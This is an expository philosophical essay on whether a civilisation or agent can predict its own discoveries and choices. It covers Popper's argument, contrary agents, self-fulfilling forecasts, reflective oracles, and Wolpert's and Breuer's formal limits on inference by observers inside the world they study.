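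Forecasters can sometimes project how fast discoveries will come without knowing what they will be. Engineers did this for decades with Moore's law. But Popper distinguished laws from trends, which can slow or reverse when the conditions behind them change. The growth curves for knowledge discussed earlier are trends. Anyone who uses one to predict the date of a knowledge singularity assumes that no discovery made before then will change the curve.

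The timing of a single discovery is even harder to predict. Fortnow and Aaronson disagree widely about when someone will prove that P ≠ NP, although they have access to the same published work.

Societies can also be predictable in outline when their details aren't. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups live on a grid, and each person prefers that no more than, say, 70% of their neighbours come from the other group. Although this preference is mild, separate neighbourhoods form repeatedly from a random start. Researchers can't deduce the final pattern directly from the rules, but they can simulate the moves quickly and see the result before it happens in a real town, which Lohse argues counts as genuine prediction.

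If a brain can be modelled accurately, a fast enough computer might predict a discovery by simulating the discoverer. An accurate model of a mathematician's brain, run a thousand times faster than the original, would produce the proof first. But the computer would have predicted the discovery only by making it, so the civilisation that owned the computer would already know the proof. The method could reveal what another civilisation was about to discover, but any preview of its owners' own next discovery would be the discovery itself.

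An outsider who knows more can predict a discovery without a simulation. A geometry teacher can predict in September that the class will know Pythagoras's theorem by June. Similarly, an advanced civilisation could predict that a younger one would eventually find out about germs and atoms. Popper's argument allows for this because it is about predicting one's own results. However, it means that the most advanced knower would be in the worst position, since nobody would be far enough ahead to predict its discoveries this way.

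### Odds on a discovery

Some of Popper's and Deutsch's admirers think it is meaningless even to assign probabilities to future discoveries. One of their examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. On 19 September 1994, after about a year of trying to repair it, he was almost ready to give up. He took a last look at why his approach had failed and suddenly saw how to make it work. No one was in a better position to judge how close the solution was, yet Wiles had no idea that he was about to find it. On this view, no one can estimate how far away a discovery is without already knowing what the solution looks like.

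One surprise is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Suppose a hundred mathematicians, each working on a different problem, all put their chance of success that day at 1%, and one of them succeeded. Their estimates would have been very good, even though the successful one would have been astonished. Wiles was also deciding whether to carry on, not trying to calculate his odds.

The betting reply is more direct. Suppose someone offers odds of 100 to 1 on whether a commercial fusion power plant will be running by 2030, and lets the other person take either side. Anyone who had no idea would be indifferent between the two sides. Most people would prefer one side, so they must think one outcome is more likely than the other.

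People can test whether feelings such as this preference are informative, though a sceptic may deny that they are evidence about undiscovered physics. The test is to collect many forecasts and check whether events rated at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. In tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some forecasters did consistently better than others on political and economic questions.

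Most of those questions concerned events no more than a few years away, and the organisers had to name the possible outcomes in advance. The betting reply is therefore convincing for fusion plants and famous conjectures, which people can describe before anyone builds the plant or proves the conjecture. It is much weaker for discoveries nobody has imagined. A forecaster can assign a 20% probability to "something else", but would have trouble explaining why the figure shouldn't be 5% or 60%.

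Popper's advice on policy requires some predictions about society. He wanted governments to learn from their policies by comparing the results with what they had expected. The blog post *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* quotes this advice to argue against Brett Hall, another of Popper's admirers, who doubts that anyone can know what results to expect when people are involved. If Hall were right, nobody could learn from a policy the way Popper recommended.

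### If there were nothing left to discover

Popper said that knowledge can't be anticipated if it grows, but after a knowledge singularity it would have little room left to grow. Mises Wire compares his argument to a professor telling students that they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Similarly, nobody can already know what people will learn only tomorrow, but that doesn't show that there is anything left to learn.

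The article accepts that there is probably a great deal left to learn, given how often discoveries have surprised people. But that conclusion comes from experience rather than logic. Step 1 of Popper's argument also rests on experience, since it assumes that knowledge will keep growing and keep changing what people do. So Popper's case against predicting history includes a broad prediction about history, though a very safe one for the next century.

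Popper's argument that future discoveries make history unpredictable would not apply to a civilisation that had finished making them. If people knew every law, had found every possible technology and had every proof that mattered to them, no later discovery of these kinds could upset their forecasts. The argument therefore doesn't show that such a state is impossible, only that people can't foresee in detail what they would learn on the way there. Once there, a civilisation could find history easier to predict than ever before, though chaos and its own choices might still make much of the future uncertain.

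The argument would still have some force if knowledge were only nearly complete. Suppose there are a million discoveries to make and a civilisation has made 99.9% of them, so that 1,000 remain. Suppose also that it will make all of them in the next century, and that each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of overturning its forecasts for that century. The chance that at least one of them does so is

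1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A single discovery can have enormous effects even if it adds almost nothing to the number of facts scientists know. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei could split, a process called nuclear fission. Less than seven years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

A civilisation could therefore predict history only if its remaining discoveries were both few and unimportant. Rescher thinks that the most important innovations are also the least predictable, partly because their unpredictability adds to their importance. This seems too strong as a general rule, since physicists predicted the Higgs boson long before they found it, and most new beetle species are minor discoveries that nobody predicts. Even without this rule, a civilisation would have to judge how much its remaining discoveries would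 matter before it knew what they were.

### Whether a knower could tell that little remains

Rescher argues that nobody can estimate how much knowledge is left to discover, since nobody can compare what we know with what we don't. Geologists can estimate how much gold is left to find because they know how large the Earth is.

He overlooks a way to estimate what is missing without knowing the total. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Turing. If a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies at random and 20 species have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A civilisation could do something similar with research by having teams work independently and counting how often they made the same discoveries. If nearly all their discoveries overlapped, teams of that kind would have little left to find.

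However, the method covers only what the same net would catch in the same places. It gives the collector no information about moths that fly at night. A new instrument or concept is like a different net, and teams that share concepts could agree perfectly while missing the same things.

Mendeleev's 1871 periodic table had a gap for germanium because the elements around it were already in place. It had no gap for argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay discovered in 1894, the year of Michelson's forecast. Argon turned out to belong to a column of elements, the noble gases, that the table had left out. Chemists who had filled every gap in the 1871 table would have thought they were finished while still missing that column.

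New discoveries can become less important even when knowledge is far from complete. In the 1870s the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce observed that William Wollaston had made very important discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer match them. Peirce thought this was typical of science, with each addition to knowledge worth less than the last. Yet within about fifty years scientists had discovered radioactivity and used quantum mechanics to explain why atoms bond. The decline Peirce noticed was probably real, but only in what chemists could discover with the ideas they had.

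According to Rescher, a perfected science would answer every question it recognised as legitimate, predict everything it considered predictable, let people do whatever is possible for them, and leave no reason to expect further major changes. He thinks a civilisation could never establish that it had met these conditions. People might have an answer to every question they asked only because they lacked the imagination to ask more. They also couldn't check that their technology was perfect without knowing what was possible, and for that they would have to rely on the science they were trying to check.

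Even a civilisation at technological maturity might therefore be unable to establish that it had got there.

The remaining evidence would be a long, failed search for new laws. If researchers kept looking for a thousand years and found none, that would surely be some evidence that none were left to find. But, like falling productivity, it wouldn't show whether science had reached "the end of the road", in Rescher's phrase, or people had only reached the limits of their abilities.

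A simple calculation shows how much silence could prove. Suppose a civilisation starts with these estimates:

- a 10% chance that its list of laws is complete
- a 10% chance that there are more laws but that they are beyond its reach
- an 80% chance that there are more laws within its reach

Suppose also that, if there are laws within reach, the yearly chance of finding one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average probability of a thousand years without a discovery is then 1 in 1,001. After those thousand years, the civilisation should lower its probability that there are laws within reach from 80% to about 0.4%. It should put each of the other two possibilities at just under 50%, because a thousand years without a discovery is certain under both.

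So the civilisation could become almost sure that its present methods would find nothing more and still have no idea whether any laws remained undiscovered. To learn more, it would need a new kind of instrument or idea. Finding a new law this way would show that its earlier methods had been too limited, while finding nothing would give it a somewhat better reason to think that its list of laws was complete.

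## Why an agent cannot fully foretell its own choices

Ismael uses the example of a box with a red light and a green light to show that a machine can make forecasts of its behavior false even if determinism is true. The box is simple enough for an electronics student to build in an afternoon. Whenever someone types in a forecast of which light will flash next, the box flashes the other one. However much the forecaster knows about the box, she can't type in a correct forecast, because the box will make whichever one she types false.

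A person can do the same. A contrary agent is any person or machine that receives a forecast of what it will do and then does the opposite.

The forecaster can still know what will happen. Once she has decided to type "green", she knows that the box will flash red, and she could write "red" on paper and be right. This case therefore limits only what she can tell the box. Several philosophers have looked for a stronger limit.

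### Forecasts that include their own effects

Popper's proof that nobody can predict their own future results goes back to a 1950 article on physics, where he argued that a calculating machine that obeys deterministic laws could not fully predict its own future states. Helmut Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, thinks the intuition behind this is a regress. The machine's forecast is an event inside the machine, so a complete forecast has to account for its own effects. The corrected forecast has further effects, which need another correction, and so on.

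The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing a later book by Popper for the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future. Fink is less convinced, as he suspects that the machine could treat the forecast and its effects as a single equation and solve it. Popper also argued from Gödel's theorem that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about whether its own information is consistent. But a machine that returned an error message to every such question would be easy to predict.

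The British brain researcher Donald MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, applied a similar idea to people. He imagined a super-scientist who can see everything in a man's brain and writes a description of it. If the description concerns the man's breathing, reading it may make him breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for this and write something that will be accurate once the man has read it. MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing any description changes that part and makes the description out of date. The scientist can rely on the description as long as he keeps it to himself, but the man would be wrong to believe it. MacKay concluded that no forecast of the man's choice is simply "the truth" for everyone, and that for the man himself the choice is logically indeterminate.

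MacKay seems to have ruled out too much. A sentence can correctly describe itself, as in "This sentence has five words", and some programs print their own complete text. So the scientist might sometimes find a description that matches the state it would produce. He can also add a condition to a forecast that the man shouldn't believe, so that everybody can believe it. For example, "He will order tea if nobody tells him so" may be true for the man as well as for the scientist. Fink finds a similar reply by the philosopher John Watkins quite convincing.

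### An agent that works out the forecast for itself

Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, did without the announcement. His contrary agent has all the information that the forecaster has, and enough time and computing power to work out what the forecaster will conclude. It also cares more about being unpredictable than about which option it gets. If tea is worth £3 to the agent and coffee £2, for example, then surprising the forecaster must be worth more than £1. The argument is short:

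1. Suppose the information implies that the agent will choose tea, and that this is correct.
2. The agent has the same information, so it also works out that the forecaster expects tea.
3. It would rather surprise the forecaster, so it chooses coffee.
4. The forecast of tea was therefore wrong, which contradicts the first step.

The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or no forecast at all. Since complete and accurate information can't imply anything false, Scriven concluded that even a forecaster who knew everything about the agent would have no grounds for a forecast. He wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," so the forecaster couldn't avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret.

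Scriven used an experiment to answer the objection that nobody could defy a forecaster who knew everything about them. Someone announces a guess about whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing forecaster would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what that forecaster would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. Since Scriven defied all ten guesses, he almost certainly defied the all-knowing forecast at least once.

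Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem. As psychologists learn more about people, they can predict more choices, but people who learn the same things can use that knowledge to become unpredictable again. He inferred that psychologists could never predict everything other psychologists do. He also remarked that, under certain conditions, monotheism is the only kind of theism compatible with omniscience, presumably because two all-knowing gods could each set out to surprise the other. The same would apply to two all-knowing machines, and rivals often have good reasons to surprise each other.

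Scriven didn't think he had refuted determinism, because scientists might still be able to explain the choice exactly after the agent had made it. Izolda Takács goes further in a recent preprint, arguing that an omniscient predictor is impossible even in the abstract and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. Neither conclusion follows from the example of the contrary agent. Laplace's demon is outside the world and tells nobody its forecasts, so no agent can react to them. The demon would know beforehand what the forecaster would type into Ismael's box, and therefore which light would flash.

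### Whether both calculations can finish

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the forecaster and the agent can both finish calculating. If the forecaster can't, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and the agent has to finish to find out which forecast to defy. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that both could finish.

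Suppose the forecaster has to simulate everything the agent does, which takes at least one more hour of computing than the agent uses. Suppose the agent also has to simulate the forecaster, which takes at least one more hour than the forecaster uses. If the agent has ten hours, the forecaster needs eleven, but then the agent needs twelve, and so on, so they can't both finish. If only the forecaster finishes, the forecast is correct, because the agent doesn't know what to defy. If only the agent finishes, the forecaster has to guess.

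So for every forecaster there may be some agent it can't predict, but it doesn't follow that there is an agent no forecaster can predict. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Lewis and Richardson also considered an agent that could delay its choice until it had done all the calculating it needed. They replied that either both sides could finish, or two unlimited opponents would calculate for ever, which they did not accept as possible even in principle.

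This seems a good answer to Scriven, but it does not apply to the box with two lights. The forecaster tells the box her prediction, so the box has nothing to calculate and a faster computer would not help her. The weaker conclusion that survives also matters for self-prediction, because an outside forecaster can always ask for a bigger computer than the agent has, but a knower trying to predict itself has only its own.

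### When a public forecast can be right

Most people react to forecasts without setting out to defy them. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it.

Suppose a pollster announces that a share *p* of voters will choose a certain candidate. The higher the forecast, the more of her supporters decide that she is safe and vote for someone else. Her actual share is

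f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the pollster announces 80%, she gets only 40%. If he announces 40%, she gets 60%. The forecast is correct only if the announced share equals the result:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p

so 1.5p = 0.8, and p is about 0.53. If the pollster announces 53.3%, some supporters desert her because of the forecast, and she gets 53.3%. This is a fixed point of the forecast, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

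Popper's regress is harmless here because each correction halves the error. A pollster who starts with a forecast of 80% and keeps correcting it gets 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%. If each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's vote by more than one point, the errors would grow instead. The pollster could still find the fixed point by solving the equation, as Fink suggested for Popper's machine.

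A fixed point must exist whenever the result changes smoothly with the forecast. The result can't be below 0% when the forecast is 0%, or above 100% when the forecast is 100%, so an unbroken curve of the result against the forecast must somewhere meet the diagonal line where the two are equal.

Scriven pointed out that the curve may have a break, most plausibly at 50%, where the forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose the candidate gets 46% if the pollster announces more than 50%, and 54% if he announces anything else. Then every forecast is wrong. A single voter can also make every exact forecast wrong. Suppose 53 people will vote for the candidate whatever the pollster says, and a contrary voter who knows this will join them only if the forecast is exactly 53. A forecast of 53 then produces 54 votes, and any other forecast produces 53. The contrary voter would need to know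 how the others would vote, but Scriven thought someone rich enough could find out by repeating the poll.

Sometimes there is more than one fixed point, meaning that several different forecasts would each come true if announced. If economists forecast that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but if the forecast is that it will survive, customers may leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be correct, so the economists can't choose between them on accuracy, and their choice would decide what happens to the bank.

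A very capable forecaster might be able to find a prediction that one person would fulfil even after hearing it. The forum post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* argues that people could defy even a formal proof of their future behaviour, making the proof wrong. A commenter replies that a superintelligence could search for a proof that people would follow once they had seen it. This seems possible for most people and most choices, since few people would skip lunch just to refute a proof that they will eat it. But no such proof exists for an agent that always does the opposite of what the proof concludes.

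### A correct forecast that says nothing

A public forecast can also be correct for the contrary agent, if forecasts can be probabilities and the agent can act at random. Let *q* be the announced probability that the agent will turn left. If *q* is above one half, the agent turns right, and if *q* is below one half, it turns left. At exactly one half, neither direction is the opposite of the forecast, so the agent can toss a coin. If it does, it turns left with probability one half, matching the forecast.

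Scriven thought his agent could also defy statistical forecasts. If the forecaster predicts that the agent will choose from the first half of its options r% of the time, the agent chooses from them (100 − r)% of the time. This defeats a forecast of 30%, because the agent chooses from the first half 70% of the time, but it fulfils a forecast of 50%. The agent could defeat that forecast too by always choosing the same option when it hears "50%", so the forecast is correct only if the agent actually tosses a coin to choose between the halves.

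The forecast is also useless, because someone who knew only that the agent had two options would have made the same one.

Reflective oracles, which the AI researchers Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, generalize this idea. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than one half?" The program may consult the oracle too. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

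Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is more than one half, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is no. If the probability were more than one half, the oracle would answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If it were less than one half, the oracle would answer no, and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, so the oracle must answer at random. An oracle can provably answer all such questions consistently, even when many programs ask about one another. But no ordinary computer program can be a reflective oracle.

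### Simulating oneself

A knower that isn't trying to be contrary might try to predict its own choices by simulating itself. Suppose that at nine o'clock it wants to know what it will decide at ten, so it starts an exact simulation that runs at twice its own speed. The simulated knower should reach ten o'clock by half past nine. But the real knower started a simulation at nine, so the simulated one must too, and this inner simulation has to run at four times the original speed. The next has to run at eight times the speed, and so on without end. All of these simulations would have to run on the original hardware, and no finite computer is fast enough.

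A cleverer method might forecast some programs without running every step, but no such method works for all programs. Suppose a program P could correctly forecast the yes-or-no answer of every program that finishes within a million steps, and could do this in 900,000 steps. We could then write a program D that runs P on D's own text and gives the opposite answer. D would finish in just over 900,000 steps, so P should forecast it correctly, but D's answer always differs from P's forecast, so P cannot exist. The general result, called the time hierarchy theorem, implies that no single method can forecast all programs in much less time than they take to run.

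Individual programs can be much easier to predict. Anyone can tell, without running it, that a program that counts to a billion and then prints "done" will print "done". Someone who always orders the same coffee can forecast tomorrow's order without simulating their brain. The computing argument therefore doesn't show that any particular choice is hard to foretell.

Seth Lloyd has used an argument of this kind to explain why people feel free. He says that, in general, people can find out for certain what they will decide only by going through the deliberation, or something at least as complex. Because of the halting problem, they can't always tell whether they will reach a decision. Ismael thinks the speed of the calculation doesn't matter, because even if people could simulate their decisions quickly, they could look at the result and then do something else. Her reply works for anyone willing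 to override the result, but Lloyd's argument still applies to those who would go along with it.

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, December 2025) combines Gödel's and Turing's theorems with chaos to argue that no agent can calculate, for every chaotic system, how far ahead its own forecasts will be accurate. This may well be true, since Turing's result often rules out a general method for answering a question about every possible system, but the paper only sketches a proof. At one point it argues that because there are infinitely many possible agents, at least one must face a truth about itself that it can't prove. An infinite number of agents doesn't guarantee this, just as an infinite number of even numbers doesn't guarantee that one of them is odd.

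The paper also has little to do with choices, because it concerns an agent's forecasts of chaotic systems. Even for these, the agent can often get a good estimate of when its forecast will fail from the usual formula for the prediction horizon, which Ganguly gives. It can also compare its past forecasts with what happened.

### Whether deliberating agents can predict themselves

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction. In his view, someone still deciding between tea and coffee can't rationally assign probabilities to choosing either.

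One argument for this concerns bets, which philosophers often use to measure how strongly people believe things. Suppose a woman hardly minds whether she has tea or coffee, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she chooses tea. She should be willing to pay almost £10 for it, because she can buy the bet and then choose tea. But she should be willing to pay just as much for a bet on coffee. If the prices measured her beliefs, she would be almost certain of choosing tea and also almost certain of choosing coffee.

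Alan Hájek disagrees with Levi and thinks that people can rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while they deliberate. Someone who has ordered soup on 90 of her last 100 visits to a café can seriously consider the menu and still think she will probably have soup. Bets may be a bad way to measure this kind of belief, because offering a bet can change the belief. Similarly, a large, cold thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of tea, but the tea still had a temperature beforehand.

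Fink suggests that someone might deliberate even if she already knew the outcome. People know many things that they aren't thinking about, so she could put the forecast out of her mind while she weighed her options. Fink admits that this seems "a little schizophrenic".

Ismael's account explains what each side gets right. She says a forecast interferes with an event when making the forecast changes what happens. Interference is negligible when people forecast the tides in New Zealand, but often large when they forecast elections or share prices. It is unavoidable when people forecast their own actions, because what they expect to do affects what they do.

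Interference can also help the forecaster. Ismael's database could not correctly answer whether it was about to display "no". But if the user asks whether it is about to display "yes", both "yes" and "no" are correct answers, because displaying either one makes it true. The database can therefore display whichever has the better consequences.

Ismael thinks decisions are like this. When someone asks herself what she will decide, any decision she makes is a correct answer. She should therefore treat the decision as open, choose the option whose consequences she prefers, and then update her other forecasts. So Levi is right that she shouldn't settle the question by examining her own habits, as if she were predicting a stranger. But this gives her no reason to ignore what she knows about those habits, and Hájek seems right that she can use that knowledge to say what she will probably do.

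### The sealed envelope

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson (2013) objects that all these arguments may rule out Bob predicting himself, but they don't rule out Alice predicting Bob. Alice can seal her written forecast in an envelope for Bob to open after he has acted, or give him an encrypted forecast and hold back the key. Aaronson thinks that if she were right every time, this would probably change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing the forecasts in advance.

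Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. Some programs can simulate any n²-step program in only about n^2.0001 steps. If n is a million, that is about 0.14% more steps, apart from a fixed overhead. Aaronson thinks the real obstacle is physical, because Alice may be unable to learn enough about Bob's brain without destroying it. He regards this as an open scientific question.

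The objection is right, so contrary agents do not prove that human choices are unpredictable. A civilisation could also know what its members will do by having some of them forecast the others in secret. But secret forecasts are hard to use without revealing them. Scriven gives the example of an insurer who expects a driver to have another serious accident and refuses to cover him. The driver learns from the refusal what the insurer expects, and may then drive more carefully and prove the forecast wrong.

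This method also couldn't cover everyone. Suppose Carol forecasts Alice, who forecasts Bob, and each forecaster needs a little more computing power than the person she forecasts. Bob can't forecast Carol, because he has less computing power than her. However many members the civilisation has, nobody is left to forecast the one with the most computing power. That member might still be predictable if it had simple habits, but nobody could count on that. If the knower is the civilisation as a whole, it has no outside forecaster unless another civilisation is watching. In the physicist David Wolpert's more general theorems, too, the forecaster is part of the world.

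### Knowing by deciding

An agent can know its future actions by deciding what to do, a way of knowing them that Alice lacks. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked how "I'm going to be sick" differs from "I'm going to go for a walk". People say they are going to be sick because they have noticed the signs. They usually know they are going for a walk because they have decided to, not because they have studied their own behaviour.

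Alice may need a detailed scan of Bob's brain to find out whether he will raise his right hand in the next second, but Bob can find out by making up his mind. As Ismael points out, this works less well for actions further in the future. Someone who decides to exercise every day this month knows what she has decided, but to judge whether she will do it, she needs ordinary evidence about herself, such as how her last three resolutions turned out.

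A machine might be much better than people at keeping its resolutions. If it decided today what it would do every day for the next century, and could be sure of sticking to the plan, it could foretell its choices for that whole period. But it couldn't let anything it learned in the meantime change the plan. If it discovered in the tenth year that one of its projects was pointless, it would have to either continue the project or give up its forecast.

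The machine could instead decide in advance how to respond to each thing it might learn. With only 20 yes-or-no questions open, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, and the machine could in principle choose an action for every one. It would then know what it would do in each case, but not which case would arise. It also couldn't plan in detail for a discovery it hadn't imagined. It could adopt a general rule, such as doing whatever seems best at the time, but it still wouldn't know what that would be.

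## What no observer inside the world can infer

Most of the arguments about self-prediction assume an agent that wants to defy its forecaster or has too little computing power. The physicist David Wolpert has proved limits that need neither assumption. They hold for any observer inside the world it studies, however intelligent it is and whatever the laws of nature. They apply to observation and memory as well as prediction.

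### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, points out that a telescope, a weather computer and an archive have something in common. Someone sets them up to answer a question, and they produce an answer. He calls anything with this structure an inference device and describes it using three things:

- U, the set of all histories that the universe could have under its laws, each covering the whole of time
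- X, the setup function, which gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it has to answer
- Y, the conclusion function, which gives the device's answer in each history, either yes (1) or no (−1)

The scientist who programs the computer or reads the telescope can count as part of the device.

A device infers a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if it has a reliable setup for each value the quantity could take. Let Γ(u) be the quantity's value in history u. For every possible value γ, there must be a setup x such that, in every history where X(u) = x,

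Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not

If the weather could be sunny, cloudy or wet, the device needs one setup that always gives the right answer to "Will it be sunny?", one for "Will it be cloudy?" and one for "Will it be wet?"

In most ways this is a low standard. The device has no time limit and can even answer after the event. It doesn't have to identify the question it is answering, and accidentally correct answers count. It could even infer the weather without ever indicating what the weather will be, if each setup occurred only in histories where the right answer was "no".

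Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, sets stricter conditions for what he calls physical knowledge than for inference, including that the device can sometimes correctly answer yes. His definition avoids a flaw in many formal theories of knowledge, where anyone who knows some facts automatically knows everything that follows from them. In those theories, someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers also knows the primes, even without a computer to find them. Physical knowledge requires inference, so a device can't know, in this sense, anything it can't infer.

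However, the standard is strict in one way, because the device must be right in every possible history with the relevant setup. A thermometer that might fail once in a billion years doesn't infer the temperature. Most of what people call knowledge would not meet this standard.

### A machine asked about its own answer

Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has some quantity it can't infer. To prove it, let the quantity be the device's own answer, so that Γ = Y. The device would need a setup that correctly answers the question "Is your answer no?" In every history with that setup, Y(u) would have to be 1 if Y(u) = −1, and −1 if Y(u) = 1. In other words,

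Y(u) = −Y(u)

which is impossible, because Y(u) is never zero. If the machine answers yes, its answer isn't no, so it is wrong. If it answers no, it should have answered yes.

Ismael's database had the same problem with a question about its own display. Wolpert shows that the problem can also arise with a question about the outside world that doesn't mention the machine. Suppose the laws are deterministic and never turn two different states of the world into the same later state. Suppose also that a machine will answer a yes-or-no question at eleven o'clock. Let V be the set of all states the world could be in at noon if the machine answers yes at eleven. The machine is asked, "Will the world be outside V at noon?" If it answers yes, the world will be inside V. If it answers no, the world will be outside V. Either answer is wrong, even though the question is only about the state of the world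 at noon.

Giving the machine more time wouldn't help, because whichever answer it gives will be wrong. A team of machines, with an overseer to choose the best one for each question, wouldn't help either, because the team would still give a final answer and so would itself count as a device. The same goes for a civilisation that reaches its conclusions collectively.

The theorem applies to memory because the definition of inference doesn't mention time. Suppose someone asks an archive at midnight, "Was the world at noon in one of the states that lead to your answering no now?" Under the same deterministic laws, the state at noon had already settled what the archive would say, so the question has a true answer about the past, but the archive can't give it correctly. If chance events between noon and midnight affect the archive's answer, the state at noon doesn't settle it, and this argument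 no longer produces an unanswerable question about noon.

In *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, Marshall (2018) quotes Wolpert describing his results as extensions of MacKay's argument about forecasts that the subject hears. Wolpert doesn't accept MacKay's version, and points out that control engineers already have methods for taking a prediction's effects into account.

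### Two devices that study each other

Suppose Alice and Bob are inference devices, and any of Alice's setups can occur together with any of Bob's. Wolpert's second theorem is that they can't both infer each other's answers.

We can see why with a grid that has a row for each of Bob's setups and a column for each of Alice's. A square is "same" if their answers always match for that pair of setups, and "different" if they never do. When someone asks Bob "Is Alice's answer yes?", he is right only if his answer is the same as hers, so he needs a row filled with "same". For "Is Alice's answer no?" he needs a row filled with "different". Alice needs a column of each kind to infer Bob's answer. But Bob's row of "same" would cross Alice's column of "different", and the square where they meet can't be both.

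Alice can still infer Bob perfectly, as in Aaronson's example of the sealed envelope, as long as Bob can't also infer her. The theorem also rules out larger circles, such as Alice inferring Bob, Bob inferring Carol and Carol inferring Alice, if every combination of their setups is possible. So a civilisation with a finite number of such members always includes at least one whose answers no other member can infer. Otherwise we could start with any member, move to someone who can infer them, then to someone who can infer that person, and eventually complete a circle. Earlier we reached a similar conclusion by assuming that forecasters need more computing power than the people they forecast, but Wolpert's version holds even if everyone has unlimited computing power.

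He also defines a more powerful ability called strong inference. Bob strongly infers Alice if he can force her into any setup he likes and, at the same time, correctly answer either question about her answer. This is similar to how a universal computer can run any other computer's program on any input.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups aren't independent. If they could, Alice would have a setup that made her answer the opposite of Bob's. Bob could then force her into that setup while correctly answering "Is Alice's answer yes?", which would make his answer the same as hers. Their answers can't be both the same and opposite. So at most one device can strongly infer all the others. If it can also infer every other quantity on some chosen list, Wolpert calls it a universal device.

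Scriven joked that only monotheism is compatible with omniscience, and Wolpert jokingly calls his own result a "monotheism theorem". According to Plus Magazine, Wolpert said that there can't even be two gods with perfect memory.

Wolpert treats the same machine at two different times as two devices, so a machine can be universal at only one moment. This limit does not by itself rule out a knower that stays nearly omniscient. A universal device must be able to force every other device into any setup, and a knower could learn a great deal and retain it without that power.

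Some devices also keep track of which question they are answering. Suppose Alice can consider 1,000 questions and answer each with yes or no, which makes 2,000 question-and-answer combinations. Bob needs at least 2,000 questions to ask about each combination separately. He then has 4,000 combinations, so Alice would need 4,000 questions to ask about all of his. If their lists of questions are finite, at least one of them cannot ask every such question about the other. This is less serious than it sounds, because Bob could number Alice's 2,000 combinations and find the right one by asking about the 11 binary digits of its number.

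### How often both can be right

These theorems concern devices that never make mistakes. Wolpert also measures the accuracy of devices that do, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. He averages over the possible questions and assumes the device uses its best setup for each.

The second theorem is then, in Wolpert's words, "barely true". Two devices can both have accuracies as close to 1 as we like if the combination of setups that causes the trouble hardly ever occurs.

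A real limit returns if the setups are statistically independent. When Alice and Bob have two equally likely setups each, the product of their accuracies can't exceed 1/4. If they are equally accurate, neither can do better than 1/2 on Wolpert's scale, which means being right 75% of the time. The following grid achieves this:

| | Alice's setup 1 | Alice's setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's setup 1 | Same | Different |
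| Bob's setup 2 | Different | Different |

Bob is always right about whether Alice's answer is no when he uses setup 2, and right half the time about whether it is yes when he uses setup 1. Alice does equally well at inferring Bob's answers. Wolpert notes that this result resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since both limit a product of two quantities.

The limit depends heavily on Alice and Bob having only two setups each. Suppose they have 100 each, all equally likely and independent. Bob's first row and Alice's first column contain only "same", and the remaining cells of Bob's second row and Alice's second column contain only "different". Bob now has one setup that is always right and another that is right in 99 cases out of 100, so he averages 99.5%, as does Alice. With more setups, both could get even closer to 100%. The second theorem therefore rules out two perfect observers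 of each other, but it allows both to be right almost all the time.

### An observer that belongs to what it observes

The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a related limit that concerns states instead of questions. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

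A robot is alone in a room with a coin. The state of the room consists of the robot's state and the coin's. The robot looks at the coin, sees heads and stores "heads" in its memory. After that, two possible states of the room differ only in the coin. In one, the coin still shows heads. In the other, something has just turned it over and the robot hasn't noticed. The robot can't tell which state the room is in, because its own state is the same in both, and any difference in its opinion would be a difference in its own state.

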